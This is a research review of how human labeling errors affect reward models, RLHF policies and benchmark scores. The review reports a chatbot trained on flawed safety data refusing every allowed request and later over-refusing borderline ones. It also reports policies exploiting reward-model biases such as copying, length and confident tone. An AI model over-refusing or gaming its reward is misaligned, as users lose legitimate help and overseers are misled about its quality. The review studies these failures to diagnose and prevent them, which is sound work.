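The policies trained on the 60,000 judgments copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text, a baseline that needs no training, to the policies' summaries 55% of the time for posts and 60% of the time for articles.

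Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The untrained model sometimes copied, and because its copies were accurate, training reinforced copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying policies were accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles, while models trained to imitate human-written summaries were accurate on only 8 and 19. If this explanation is right, the labelers broke no rules, and the fault was a gap in their instructions.

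The second explanation is that labelers took a shortcut by checking for copied sentences, which was faster than checking accuracy. Unlike the first explanation, this would account for labelers preferring copies to summaries written by people. The copying rates and preferences are measurements, but the shortcut is closer to an inference because Ziegler and colleagues don't report how many labelers took it.

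For news, labelers often had good reason to prefer copied sentences. The better-trained labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's 2020 project, also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 comparisons in which labelers had strongly favored the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. These summaries were probably highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

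In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 OpenAI's retrained workforce rated simple copying poorly. The reversal may be partly due to the 2020 team filtering out very short summaries, which were usually bad. Still, it suggests that the 2019 labelers judged Reddit summaries by a different standard than the researchers intended.

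### Why the evaluation didn't catch it

Scale's labelers supplied both the training data and the final evaluation, using the same instructions for both. The 96% is therefore evidence that the policy had learned what these labelers rewarded, but not that they rewarded the right thing. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason, and they published samples so readers could judge for themselves. Taking the majority of three labelers couldn't correct a habit that most of them shared.

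Labelers' preferences conflicted with measures that didn't depend on them, such as ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on human-written summaries and then on labelers' judgments. This model scored higher on ROUGE than the copying policy for both kinds of text, and it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for posts and 30% for articles. Labelers still preferred the copying policy 80% of the time for posts and 74% for articles.

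The labelers may still have been right. The model that copied less was accurate on only 11 of 30 posts and 20 of 30 articles, so a labeler who followed the guideline and penalized made-up information would often have chosen the copy too. ROUGE is also a poor guide to quality. But when two measures disagree this much, the summaries are worth reading, and anyone who read them would have quickly noticed the copying.

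### What OpenAI changed in 2020

In 2019, OpenAI collected labels while the model was training, so some of a bad labeler's work could already be in the reward model by the time anyone noticed. In 2020, besides paying labelers by the hour and talking to them directly, OpenAI had them label large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the labels.

New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept only the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It later showed labelers the cases where they disagreed with each other.

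The team also asked labelers to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post. This exposed summaries that only made sense to someone who had read the original. It also made labelers think about the summary before they could check it for copying, though the team doesn't give this as a reason. The new guideline asked for clarity and conciseness as well as accuracy, so labelers could reject a rambling sentence even if it was copied from the post.

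Afterwards, human feedback no longer consistently pushed models towards copying. The 2020 team measured how much of a summary's wording also appeared in the post, in the same order. After training on human feedback, this overlap fell from 49% to 46% for the larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one.

Better labeling doesn't explain all of the improvement, however, because the 2020 policies also started from models that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. In 2019, the same change in starting point cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% for posts, with the old labelers and instructions. The new starting point may have caused most of the reduction in copying, while the new labeling process may have mattered more for overall quality.

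The 2020 reward models also had a bias toward longer summaries that the labelers didn't fully share. People edited summaries to improve them, and other people compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only about 66%. Some of the preference for length therefore arose when the reward model generalized from the labels.

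On a forum where people share embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher if "What should I do?" was added to the end. More than half of the training posts came from one forum about relationships, where people often ask for advice. Labelers could have judged all those posts correctly and still left the reward model with a rule that was wrong elsewhere. OpenAI's later work on refusals had a similar problem, with worse results.

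### The chatbot that refused every allowed request

Mu and colleagues wanted a chatbot that refused dangerous requests and answered harmless ones, even on sensitive subjects. They were testing an alternative to human labels and needed a model trained on such labels for comparison. The labelers had been doing similar work for months and knew the policy well. For each request, they generated four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. When the model should have refused, a perfect refusal earned a 7, a rambling one less, and a response with forbidden content a 1.

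The guideline told labelers to make the four scores as varied as possible but didn't say how often the responses to an allowed request should include a refusal. Labelers could get a good spread of scores from one excellent answer, one vague one, one with mistakes and one that was useless, which gave the reward model no low-rated refusal to learn from. Only a third of the data on allowed requests contained a negative example, by which Mu and colleagues seem to mean a low-rated refusal.

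This left three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The training set contained 2,679 requests that the model should flatly refuse and 2,679 that it should answer. The ratio would be exactly three to one if every request in the first group led to a good refusal and a third of those in the second led to a bad one.

This safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. After reinforcement learning, the policy refused every allowed request in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect score for safety, so a developer who measured only safety would have missed the problem.

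Mu and colleagues then looked at the reward model's scores. On allowed requests, it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. A near-tie doesn't obviously lead to refusing everything, but it removes most of the cost of refusing by mistake. Suppose that refusing a dangerous request earns 3 points more than answering it, and refusing an allowed one loses only 0.1. If p is the chance that a request is allowed, refusing pays whenever:

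3(1 − p) > 0.1p

This holds for any p below 0.97, so the best strategy is to refuse unless the request is at least 97% likely to be allowed. If a mistaken refusal also lost 3 points, the threshold would be 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a policy could become extremely cautious even if the reward model never scores a refusal above a good answer.

To repair the data, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals and, for every allowed request, replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses with one of them. After retraining, the model no longer refused everything. This is stronger evidence than in the summarizer's case, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behavior changed with it. They describe only one run before the repair and one after, but the model is unlikely to have stopped refusing everything by chance.

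The repaired model still refused too often. In a test graded by researchers who didn't know which model had written each response, it answered 84.7% of allowed requests, while a model trained without any safety data answered 98.1%. But the repaired model never produced forbidden content in that test, while the other model avoided it 93.6% of the time.

The remaining refusals were probably concentrated in borderline requests. The test contained 283 allowed requests, and up to 198 of them came from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In a separate automated test, the repaired model refused 4.5% of the XSTest questions. If all 198 were included here and the same rate held, XSTest would account for about 9 of the model's 43 refusals. The other 34 would have come from the remaining 85 requests, a refusal rate of 40%. Those requests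 were messages from real users that an automated filter had flagged but the researchers considered acceptable.

It isn't clear how much of this remaining over-refusal comes from the original gap. Fifty stock refusals may not have been enough to teach the reward model what a bad refusal looks like, or any safety data might make a model somewhat more cautious. Mu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on outdated safety data also led to frequent over-refusal, so labels made under a guideline the developer has since replaced can cause the same problem.

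The fault in the original data was in which responses the labelers rated. Error models that estimate a flip rate would not have detected it, because every rating could have been correct. Mu and colleagues audited samples of labels weekly but discovered the problem only after training a policy.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Guidelines often require labelers to judge several qualities separately, such as accuracy and relevance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people can do this. They instructed crowd workers to check each chatbot response for specific kinds of error, to judge each kind separately where possible, and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

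As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. These were obviously irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower than the one beside it over 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. Yet they also marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. The researchers suspect that people first form a general impression of a response, which then influences every other judgment.

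In the main experiment, the researchers told chatbots to answer in a cautious or assertive tone and hid this instruction from the workers. The researchers checked a sample of the responses for errors themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Responses marked factually wrong by workers | Responses marked factually wrong by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No tone requested | 4.3% | 20.3% |
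| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers missed many errors in responses of every tone, but far more in assertive ones. Their error counts ranked the three tones by accuracy in the reverse of the researchers' order, with the assertive responses as the most accurate rather than the least.

The reversal is less certain than it looks. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 to 60 responses per tone, with 6 errors in the cautious responses and 14 in the assertive ones, so the true difference could be small. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and may have been stricter than the guideline required.

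Many workers probably didn't look everything up. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses checked, and median pay in every experiment was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That isn't long to read a prompt and two responses, check every fact and consider several other kinds of error. Skipping the lookup would violate the protocol, but Hosking and colleagues didn't record who skipped it. A worker who looked up only the claims that seemed doubtful would miss more errors in a confident answer.

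A separate group gave each response an overall score based on whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did, and more assertive responses tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). The instructions allowed workers to reward confidence, and may partly explain these results, because workers who checked for errors first gave overall scores that reflected the errors more closely.

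There is less evidence that this changes trained models. Hosking and colleagues compared two existing models rather than training their own. One was Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and the other was a Cohere model that used preference scores differently. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 was more assertive. The two models differed in many other respects, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

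In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found a case where training on human labels reduced the reward for style. They compared a reward model before and after training on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model scored eloquent responses 1.40 points higher than otherwise similar ones before this training, and 0.81 points higher afterwards. However, eloquence isn't the same as assertiveness, and the earlier version had itself learned partly from human preferences about summaries.

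More recent work is mixed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still lists labelers' preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labelers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people corrected labels suggested by an AI, found only a weak tendency to underreport errors to save effort. Offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference. These results suggest that shortcuts aren't inevitable and that money doesn't reliably prevent them, but correcting labels on an objective task is quite different from judging whether a confident paragraph is true.

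### Why a small, consistent error can matter more than a large random one

Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it ran to completion:

chance after training ∝ chance before training × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For Reddit summaries, they set β to 0.03 and scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1. If the reward model scored a copied summary 0.1 points above an equally good original one, the odds of copying would rise by a factor of e^(0.1/0.03), or about 28. A model that had copied 10% of the time would then copy 76% of the time. With a bonus of 0.2 points, it would copy 99% of the time. Real training stops short of this limit, but a small bias can still make an occasional behavior the most common one.

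Random errors don't favor any kind of response that the policy could exploit in this way, and reward models tend not to learn isolated mistakes. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs it had trained on. A separate language model agreed with the human label on 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times. Some of the labels that the reward model disagreed with were probably mistakes, although the two models could also share a bias.

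During one run in the 2019 project, in which labelers were supposed to favor cheerful text, a bug consistently reversed the sign of the reward. The labelers followed their instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, even after innocent openings. The labelers had no way to stop the run, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only when training had finished.

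OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a recent, less alarming example, in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses were about 78 times as likely as others to mention goblins. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to ChatGPT's other personalities. Whether or not the reward came from human labelers, a slight, unintended preference was enough to change several generations of models.

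Random labeling errors can also do harm if the optimization is strong enough. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the summaries with the highest rewards were the ones people liked least. The paper attributes this to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on. Labeling errors of any kind would make the reward model's scores even less reliable, and strong optimization tends to push a policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates.

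## How much labeling error can training absorb?

Training can absorb a lot of random error in preference labels. In one experiment, training still improved a model when 45% of the labels were wrong. Errors in the answer keys used to train models on math and code are harder to absorb, because the same mistake earns a reward every time.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Some check whether a reward model can pick the better response in new preference pairs. Others judge the text that the policy writes. A third test checks whether that text stays good when the policy is heavily optimized against the reward model, which eventually made the summaries worse in OpenAI's 2020 project. A reward model can do well on new pairs and still fail this last test.

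### Random flips and policy quality

Gao and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the main source of the 20–40% figure, also measured how wrong labels affect a policy. For each prompt, they drew eight responses from a small language model, grouped them into four pairs, and labeled each pair with a large reward model's preference, which they treated as correct. They then corrupted the labels in one of three ways: flipping each label with the same probability, flipping labels more often when the reward model's two scores were close, or adding random noise to each score before comparing them. They trained the small model on these labels with DPO and counted how often the reward model preferred the small model's responses after training to its responses from before.

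At error rates below 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The abstract includes the 30-point drop but not the fact that it applies only at these higher error rates. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat its earlier version more than half the time, but with 50% wrong, training made the model worse.

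Damage grows faster as the flip rate nears 50% because the useful signal in randomly flipped labels is proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. Going from 10% to 20% reduces the signal from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of a quarter, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to zero. The amount of data probably helped too. The summarization task had 93,000 training prompts, enough for about 370,000 pairs, so many random errors could cancel out.

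The three kinds of corruption did about equal harm at the same error rate. But all three are random error, and none favors responses with a particular trait, such as length or confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the kind of error is unimportant.

### Accuracy on new pairs

More recent work explains when random flips do little harm. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that a model will rank almost all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate stays below:

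1/2 − constant × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

N is the number of labels, and γ measures how tightly the model's internal representations of similar items cluster. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks the required distance between the error rate and 50% by a factor of nearly eight. Reducing γ from 2 to 1/8 makes that distance 8.5 times as large. The proof also assumes that the two kinds of item are far enough apart, that labels flip independently, and that training stops early.

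Im and Li tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that express a certain attitude or its opposite. The model's average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make acausal trades, but only 5.1 apart for desire to remove safety precautions. As the researchers flipped more labels, accuracy held up longer on the acausal-trade statements than on the safety statements. A smaller model separated the safety statements even less well, and flipped labels reduced its accuracy more easily. A flip rate that is harmless for one model can therefore harm another trained on the same data.

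These statements are much simpler than most preference pairs, and the researchers tested the models' rankings of answers, not the text they generated. Im and Li expect their result to hold for items with different flip rates if the average rate is used. That seems right only when differences in flip rate are unrelated to content. When a quarter of labelers always choose the longer answer, an average of 15% altered labels can reverse a ranking.

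Afsharrad and colleagues tested a reward model that learns from ratings between −3 and +3 instead of two-way choices. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human ratings, and evaluated it on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks which of two responses a reward model scores higher. With the original labels, it averaged 84.3%.

They first moved ratings up or down one level at random. The average was 84.6% even when they moved every rating. The moves go in both directions and tend to cancel out, so they aren't systematic error, although the paper calls them "systematic shift noise". A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so it is unsurprising that the model still ranked responses well.

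Afsharrad and colleagues next replaced ratings with random ones. The average fell to 80.4% when they replaced a quarter of the ratings, 75.7% for half and 53.2% for all of them. The model is less tolerant of error than the shares of replaced ratings suggest. Only three of the seven possible ratings favor the wrong response, so replacing half the ratings reverses about 21% of the preferences. The drop to 80.4% may be partly chance, since the average rose by 3.8 points between the runs with 75% and 100% of ratings shifted. They ran these tests only on their own method, so the results don't show that it resists errors better than a standard reward model.

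### How noisy are public datasets?

To apply these results, a developer needs to know roughly how many of its own labels are wrong. When Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on public datasets, it flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF (a widely used dataset from Anthropic), and 48% in SHP. They do not report checking the flags by hand.

The format of the data may explain much of this range. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 pairs in its training set, which suggests that they treated each response as a separate item. The better of two bad responses would then be labeled good, and a program that checked it alone would tend to flag the label as wrong. The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they score responses individually.

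Uncertainty about the original labels also affects experiments that add errors on purpose. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25–30% of HH-RLHF's labels are already noisy. If 25% are wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all labels at random, the total error rate is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%, rather than 55%, because some flips correct a mistake. The damage starts to accelerate at 40%.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

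For math and code, developers often train the policy without a reward model. The policy attempts a problem several times, and a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches the answer key. A human error in the key produces a wrong reward on every attempt.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes two claims from 2025 that this kind of training tolerates very bad data. According to the paper, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and others) reported that on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems, a model trained only on wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers, and Lv and others reported large improvements even with 40% of the rewards flipped at random.

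The "wrong" answers in the first study came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the key listed only one, while other answers were correct but in a different format. They used GPT-5 models and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

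They then trained the same model on the cleaned-up wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other math competitions. The average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

The hidden correct answers may not explain the whole disagreement. If accuracy falls linearly as the error rate rises, having 16.4% of the answers correct should add about 1.5 points, but the two results on MATH-500 differ by at least 4. A small share of correct answers may help more than a linear relationship predicts, or part of the difference may be chance, since scores on a 500-question test can easily vary by two or three points.

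The choice of comparison also matters. *Spurious Rewards* emphasized that training on wrong answers improved the model by up to 24 points. But Zhu and Kang found that a model did at least as well when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, right or wrong. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from learning the expected format. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer than it had before training.

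The study by Lv and others used a different kind of error, which flips individual rewards. If 40% of the rewards flip at random, right answers still earn a reward 60% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time, so training favors the right answer on average.

A mistake in the answer key has a different effect. The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With the correct key, the ten right attempts score +0.77 and the others −1.29. If the key contains the common wrong answer, the four attempts that match it score +1.73 and the ten right ones −0.58. Training then pushes the model toward that wrong answer every time the problem comes up.

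The model learns its own mistakes especially easily. Zhu and Kang report that it earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. Human mistakes might not resemble the model's own so closely, so they also tested BIRD, a dataset with real errors that pairs questions about databases with the code that should answer them. They checked 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another verified it.

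In one experiment, five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were trained separately on the original and corrected versions of 600 examples. On a separately corrected test, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. Human labeling errors can therefore substantially harm even large models. With only 600 examples, though, the errors had less chance to cancel out than they would in a large dataset.

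### Comparing the remedies

Developers can change the training method, remove suspicious labels, correct them, or collect more labels per item. *PORT* has the fairest comparison of training methods, because Zhu and colleagues retrained a range of existing methods under identical conditions. The table gives win rates, judged by a GPT model, after they flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which a reward model stands in for human judges.

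| Method | How it handles errors | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ignores them | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Conservative DPO | Uses a more cautious loss | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust DPO | Corrects the loss for the flip rate | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| fDPO | Filters pairs | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| SamS | Selects pairs during training | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| Dr. DPO | Gives suspicious pairs less weight | 61.6% | 52.5% |
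| PORT | Gives suspicious words less weight | 67.6% | 53.6% |

The corrected loss beat the cautious one on both models, as expected from the theory. Both filtering methods, fDPO and SamS, also beat the cautious loss, though fDPO's margin on LLaMA2-7B was only 0.2 points. Of the two, only SamS beat the corrected loss. PORT scored highest on LLaMA2-7B and was indistinguishable from SamS on Qwen3-4B.

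PORT may do better partly because it is a better training method even on clean data, and not only because it tolerates labeling errors. On HH-RLHF, it won 65.9% of comparisons with 40% of labels flipped, while ordinary DPO won 59.3% with only 20% flipped. Zhu and colleagues tested no flip rate below 20%, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of a reward model's training labels, then compared remedies by how accurately the model predicted scores. On HelpSteer, ordinary training had a squared error of 0.083. A standard corrected loss and an early filtering method each reduced it only to 0.080, while the researchers' own filter reduced it to 0.063. On UltraFeedback, their filter reduced the error less, from 0.120 to 0.107.

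None of the five improved training methods that Zhu and Kang tested made up for errors in the answer keys. With half the answers wrong, every method scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary training on correct answers. One method adjusts for a known error rate, but it failed even though the researchers gave it the true rate, probably because it assumes that errors occur at random, not repeatedly on the same problem. It also didn't consistently help on the original BIRD data, whereas correcting the examples did.

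Good evidence also supports relabeling preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public preference pairs, some labeled by people and some by AI. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve their reward model, but adding pairs that had passed checks by people, language models and other reward models did.

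Reversing the rejected labels helped further. The final model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million pairs that passed, and 88.6 when Liu and colleagues added rejected pairs with the labels reversed. If the rejected labels had been random, reversing them would have taught the model nothing, so many of them were probably wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standard.

The instructions for relabeling made a large difference. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, Liu and colleagues had the same people check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

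- Seeing only the conversation and the two responses, they raised the score by 0.4 points.
- With a description of the task and a guideline written for each item, they raised it by 1.1.
- Under the full protocol, which also let them use AI tools and required a web search for factual claims, they raised it by 3.2.

The three sets of pairs already differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, which may account for the first improvement, but the third is too large to explain this way. Asking people to look again may therefore achieve little unless they also get better instructions and a way to check the facts.

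None of these studies varied the number of labels per item, but theory gives a rough estimate of the effect when errors are random flips. At a flip rate of 20%, training on single labels would need 2.8 times as many pairs as training on perfect labels, and a majority vote among three labelers would cut that to 1.6 times. Each pair would then be worth about 1.7 single-label pairs but would require three labels instead of one. If new pairs are cheap, labeling more of them is better than relabeling the same ones. Repeated labels make more sense when pairs are scarce or when the developer wants to find out where labelers disagree.

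### When filtering removes correct labels

Filters often remove hard items along with wrong labels, because both look uncertain. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their large reward model had a clear preference. This didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, since clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. It helped when errors were more common on close pairs, even though it removed over half the data. Stricter filtering left too little data and made the policy worse.

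Many of the removed labels were correct. In the version of the experiment where labels on close pairs flipped more often and 20% of all labels were wrong, 75% of the labels on pairs of summaries that differed by one point of reward would still have been right. The filter that worked best would have removed all of them. This can be worthwhile when the model can learn the same thing from easy pairs, but not when the hard pairs are the ones that matter, such as borderline safety requests. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage because it used the same reward model that defined the correct answers.

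Methods that reduce a pair's weight instead of removing it depend on timing. Zhu and colleagues show that, with uniform random label flips, reducing weights tends to help once the flip rate is higher than the average probability the model gives to the wrong response. That average starts at 50%, because an untrained model gives both responses an equal chance. If the flip rate is 30%, reducing weights at the start of training removes more correct information than error. It becomes useful later, when the model can rank most of the correctly labeled pairs and is starting to memorize the mislabeled ones.

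Even then, the method slows learning on hard items. Zhu and colleagues divided 128 pairs of responses by how clearly the untrained model distinguished them. The model trained with PORT learned the less distinct pairs much more slowly, although a separate reward model agreed with 59% of the labels on those pairs.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter, which compares labels on similar texts, could fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If most labelers mark every mention of bleach as unsafe, the few who correctly mark household advice as safe will look like the ones making mistakes.

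### Heavy optimization

None of these experiments shows what happens when a policy trains for a long time against a reward model learned from deliberately corrupted labels. Gao et al. and Zhu et al. used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, so the policy can't search for new ones that a flawed reward model overrates.

Pan and colleagues did use their reward models for reinforcement learning, but for only 20 steps, partly to avoid over-optimization. Their filter reduced the reward model's squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 36%. The Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with this reward model scored 74.5% on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 72.7% for the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. The much more accurate reward model made only a small difference to the policy over this short run, but the difference could grow over a longer one, because the policy would have more time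 to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Average accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts narrow and large mistakes equally, while optimization favors the responses that a reward model overrates most. Afsharrad and colleagues measured the size of mistakes on RewardBench without adding any label errors. When their model scored the wrong response higher, the average margin was 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for a standard reward model. The two models may use different scales, so the smaller margin may not be an improvement. Multiplying every reward by ten would make each mistake ten times as large without changing any ranking.

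The closest evidence on longer training comes from corrupted answer keys. When Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answers with random whole numbers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. They stopped this run after two passes through the data because earlier trials had collapsed by then. The reason for the collapse isn't obvious, since few attempts would match a random number and earn any reward. But a random answer key is a much cruder fault than a slightly biased reward model.

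### Do random flips predict the effect of real errors?

Experiments that flip labels at random seem to predict the damage to ordinary training better than they predict how well a remedy will work. On HH-RLHF, Zhu and colleagues compared uniform flips with flips concentrated on close pairs, both at an overall rate of 40%. Ordinary DPO did about equally badly with both, winning 53.4% of comparisons with uniform flips and 53.5% with concentrated ones. Two remedies did worse with the concentrated flips, as Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 61.8% to 58.5% and PORT's from 65.9% to 62.5%. A remedy tested only on uniform flips may therefore look better than it will perform on real data, where people probably make more mistakes on close calls.

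The error rate of an answer key isn't enough to predict how much the errors will harm training. When every answer in the key was wrong, plausible answers left the model about as good as rewarding the right format would have, but random numbers made it much worse than it was before training.

Only two of these studies repaired real errors. Zhu and Kang worked with BIRD, and Liu and colleagues worked with public preference data that mixes human and AI labels. Neither study separated protocol violations from other problems. Some errors in BIRD come from ambiguous questions, which are closer to gaps in the instructions than to violations, and some rejected preference labels may reflect differences in taste. The improvement from better relabeling instructions is the closest thing to a measured effect of how labelers work, but it reflects both clearer guidelines and better tools.

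The preference experiments also didn't test errors caused by a shortcut that labelers share, such as always choosing the longer response. Training tolerated 20% or even 45% random error in these experiments, but that isn't evidence that it can tolerate as much systematic error.

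## What do labeling errors do to evaluations?

When a label in a test is wrong, a model is penalized for giving the right answer. If these errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes, they lower good models' scores and shrink the gaps between models, but usually don't change the ranking. But a model that has learned the labelers' mistakes can outrank a better one. Wrong labels are an even bigger problem in tests for rare failures, because they can easily outnumber the failures.

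### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a model is right on a share a of the items in a two-way task, such as marking texts safe or unsafe, and a share e of the test's labels are wrong. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

On a test with 10% wrong labels, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, with 85.5 points from right answers on correctly labeled items and 0.5 points from wrong answers that match wrong labels. A perfect model would score 90%.

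If 10% of the labels on a yes/no test are wrong at random, a model that is right 95% of the time would score 86%, and a weaker model that is right 90% of the time would score 82%. The real gap of five points becomes four. In general, a label error rate of e multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e. The better model makes half as many mistakes as the weaker one, but the test shows error rates of 14% and 18%. On a test of 1,000 items, the wrong labels also increase the margin of error on the better model's score from about 1.4 points to 2.2.

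Labeling errors do a little less damage on open-ended questions. A wrong answer rarely matches a wrong answer key, so the score is close to a(1 − e) and gaps between scores shrink by the factor 1 − e.

The ranking can reverse if the models' mistakes aren't independent of the labelers' mistakes. Suppose another model is right on 92% of the correctly labeled items but repeats the labelers' mistake on 80% of the mislabeled ones. Its real accuracy is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 85%. Its score against the labels is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 91%, which is higher than the 86% scored by the model that is right 95% of the time.

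Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a possible case of wrong labels inflating a model's score. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items where stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the label. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would add two points to its score.

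The method selects items where strong models disagree with the label, which partly explains why most models have low agreement with those labels, but not why one model is an exception. Land and Bikel suggest that this model's 40 million training pairs may have overlapped with the benchmarks' sources, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. They can't tell which from its answers. Some of the improvement that Skywork's developers got from reversing rejected labels could also reflect agreement with the benchmarks' mistakes.

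### Audits of popular benchmarks

Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that widely used test sets contained many label errors, and that these errors could affect how models ranked. Newer benchmarks have the same problem, partly because developers build them from older ones. Land and Bikel found that errors from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants.

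Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. These figures imply that 6–7% of the roughly 19,000 items analyzed had one of these problems. This is a rough estimate because an AI model made the final judgments.

The most disputed benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The research organization FutureHouse checked its biology and chemistry answers against published research and found about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used an AI agent and independent experts to check 321 text-only questions. The literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended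 on interpretation.

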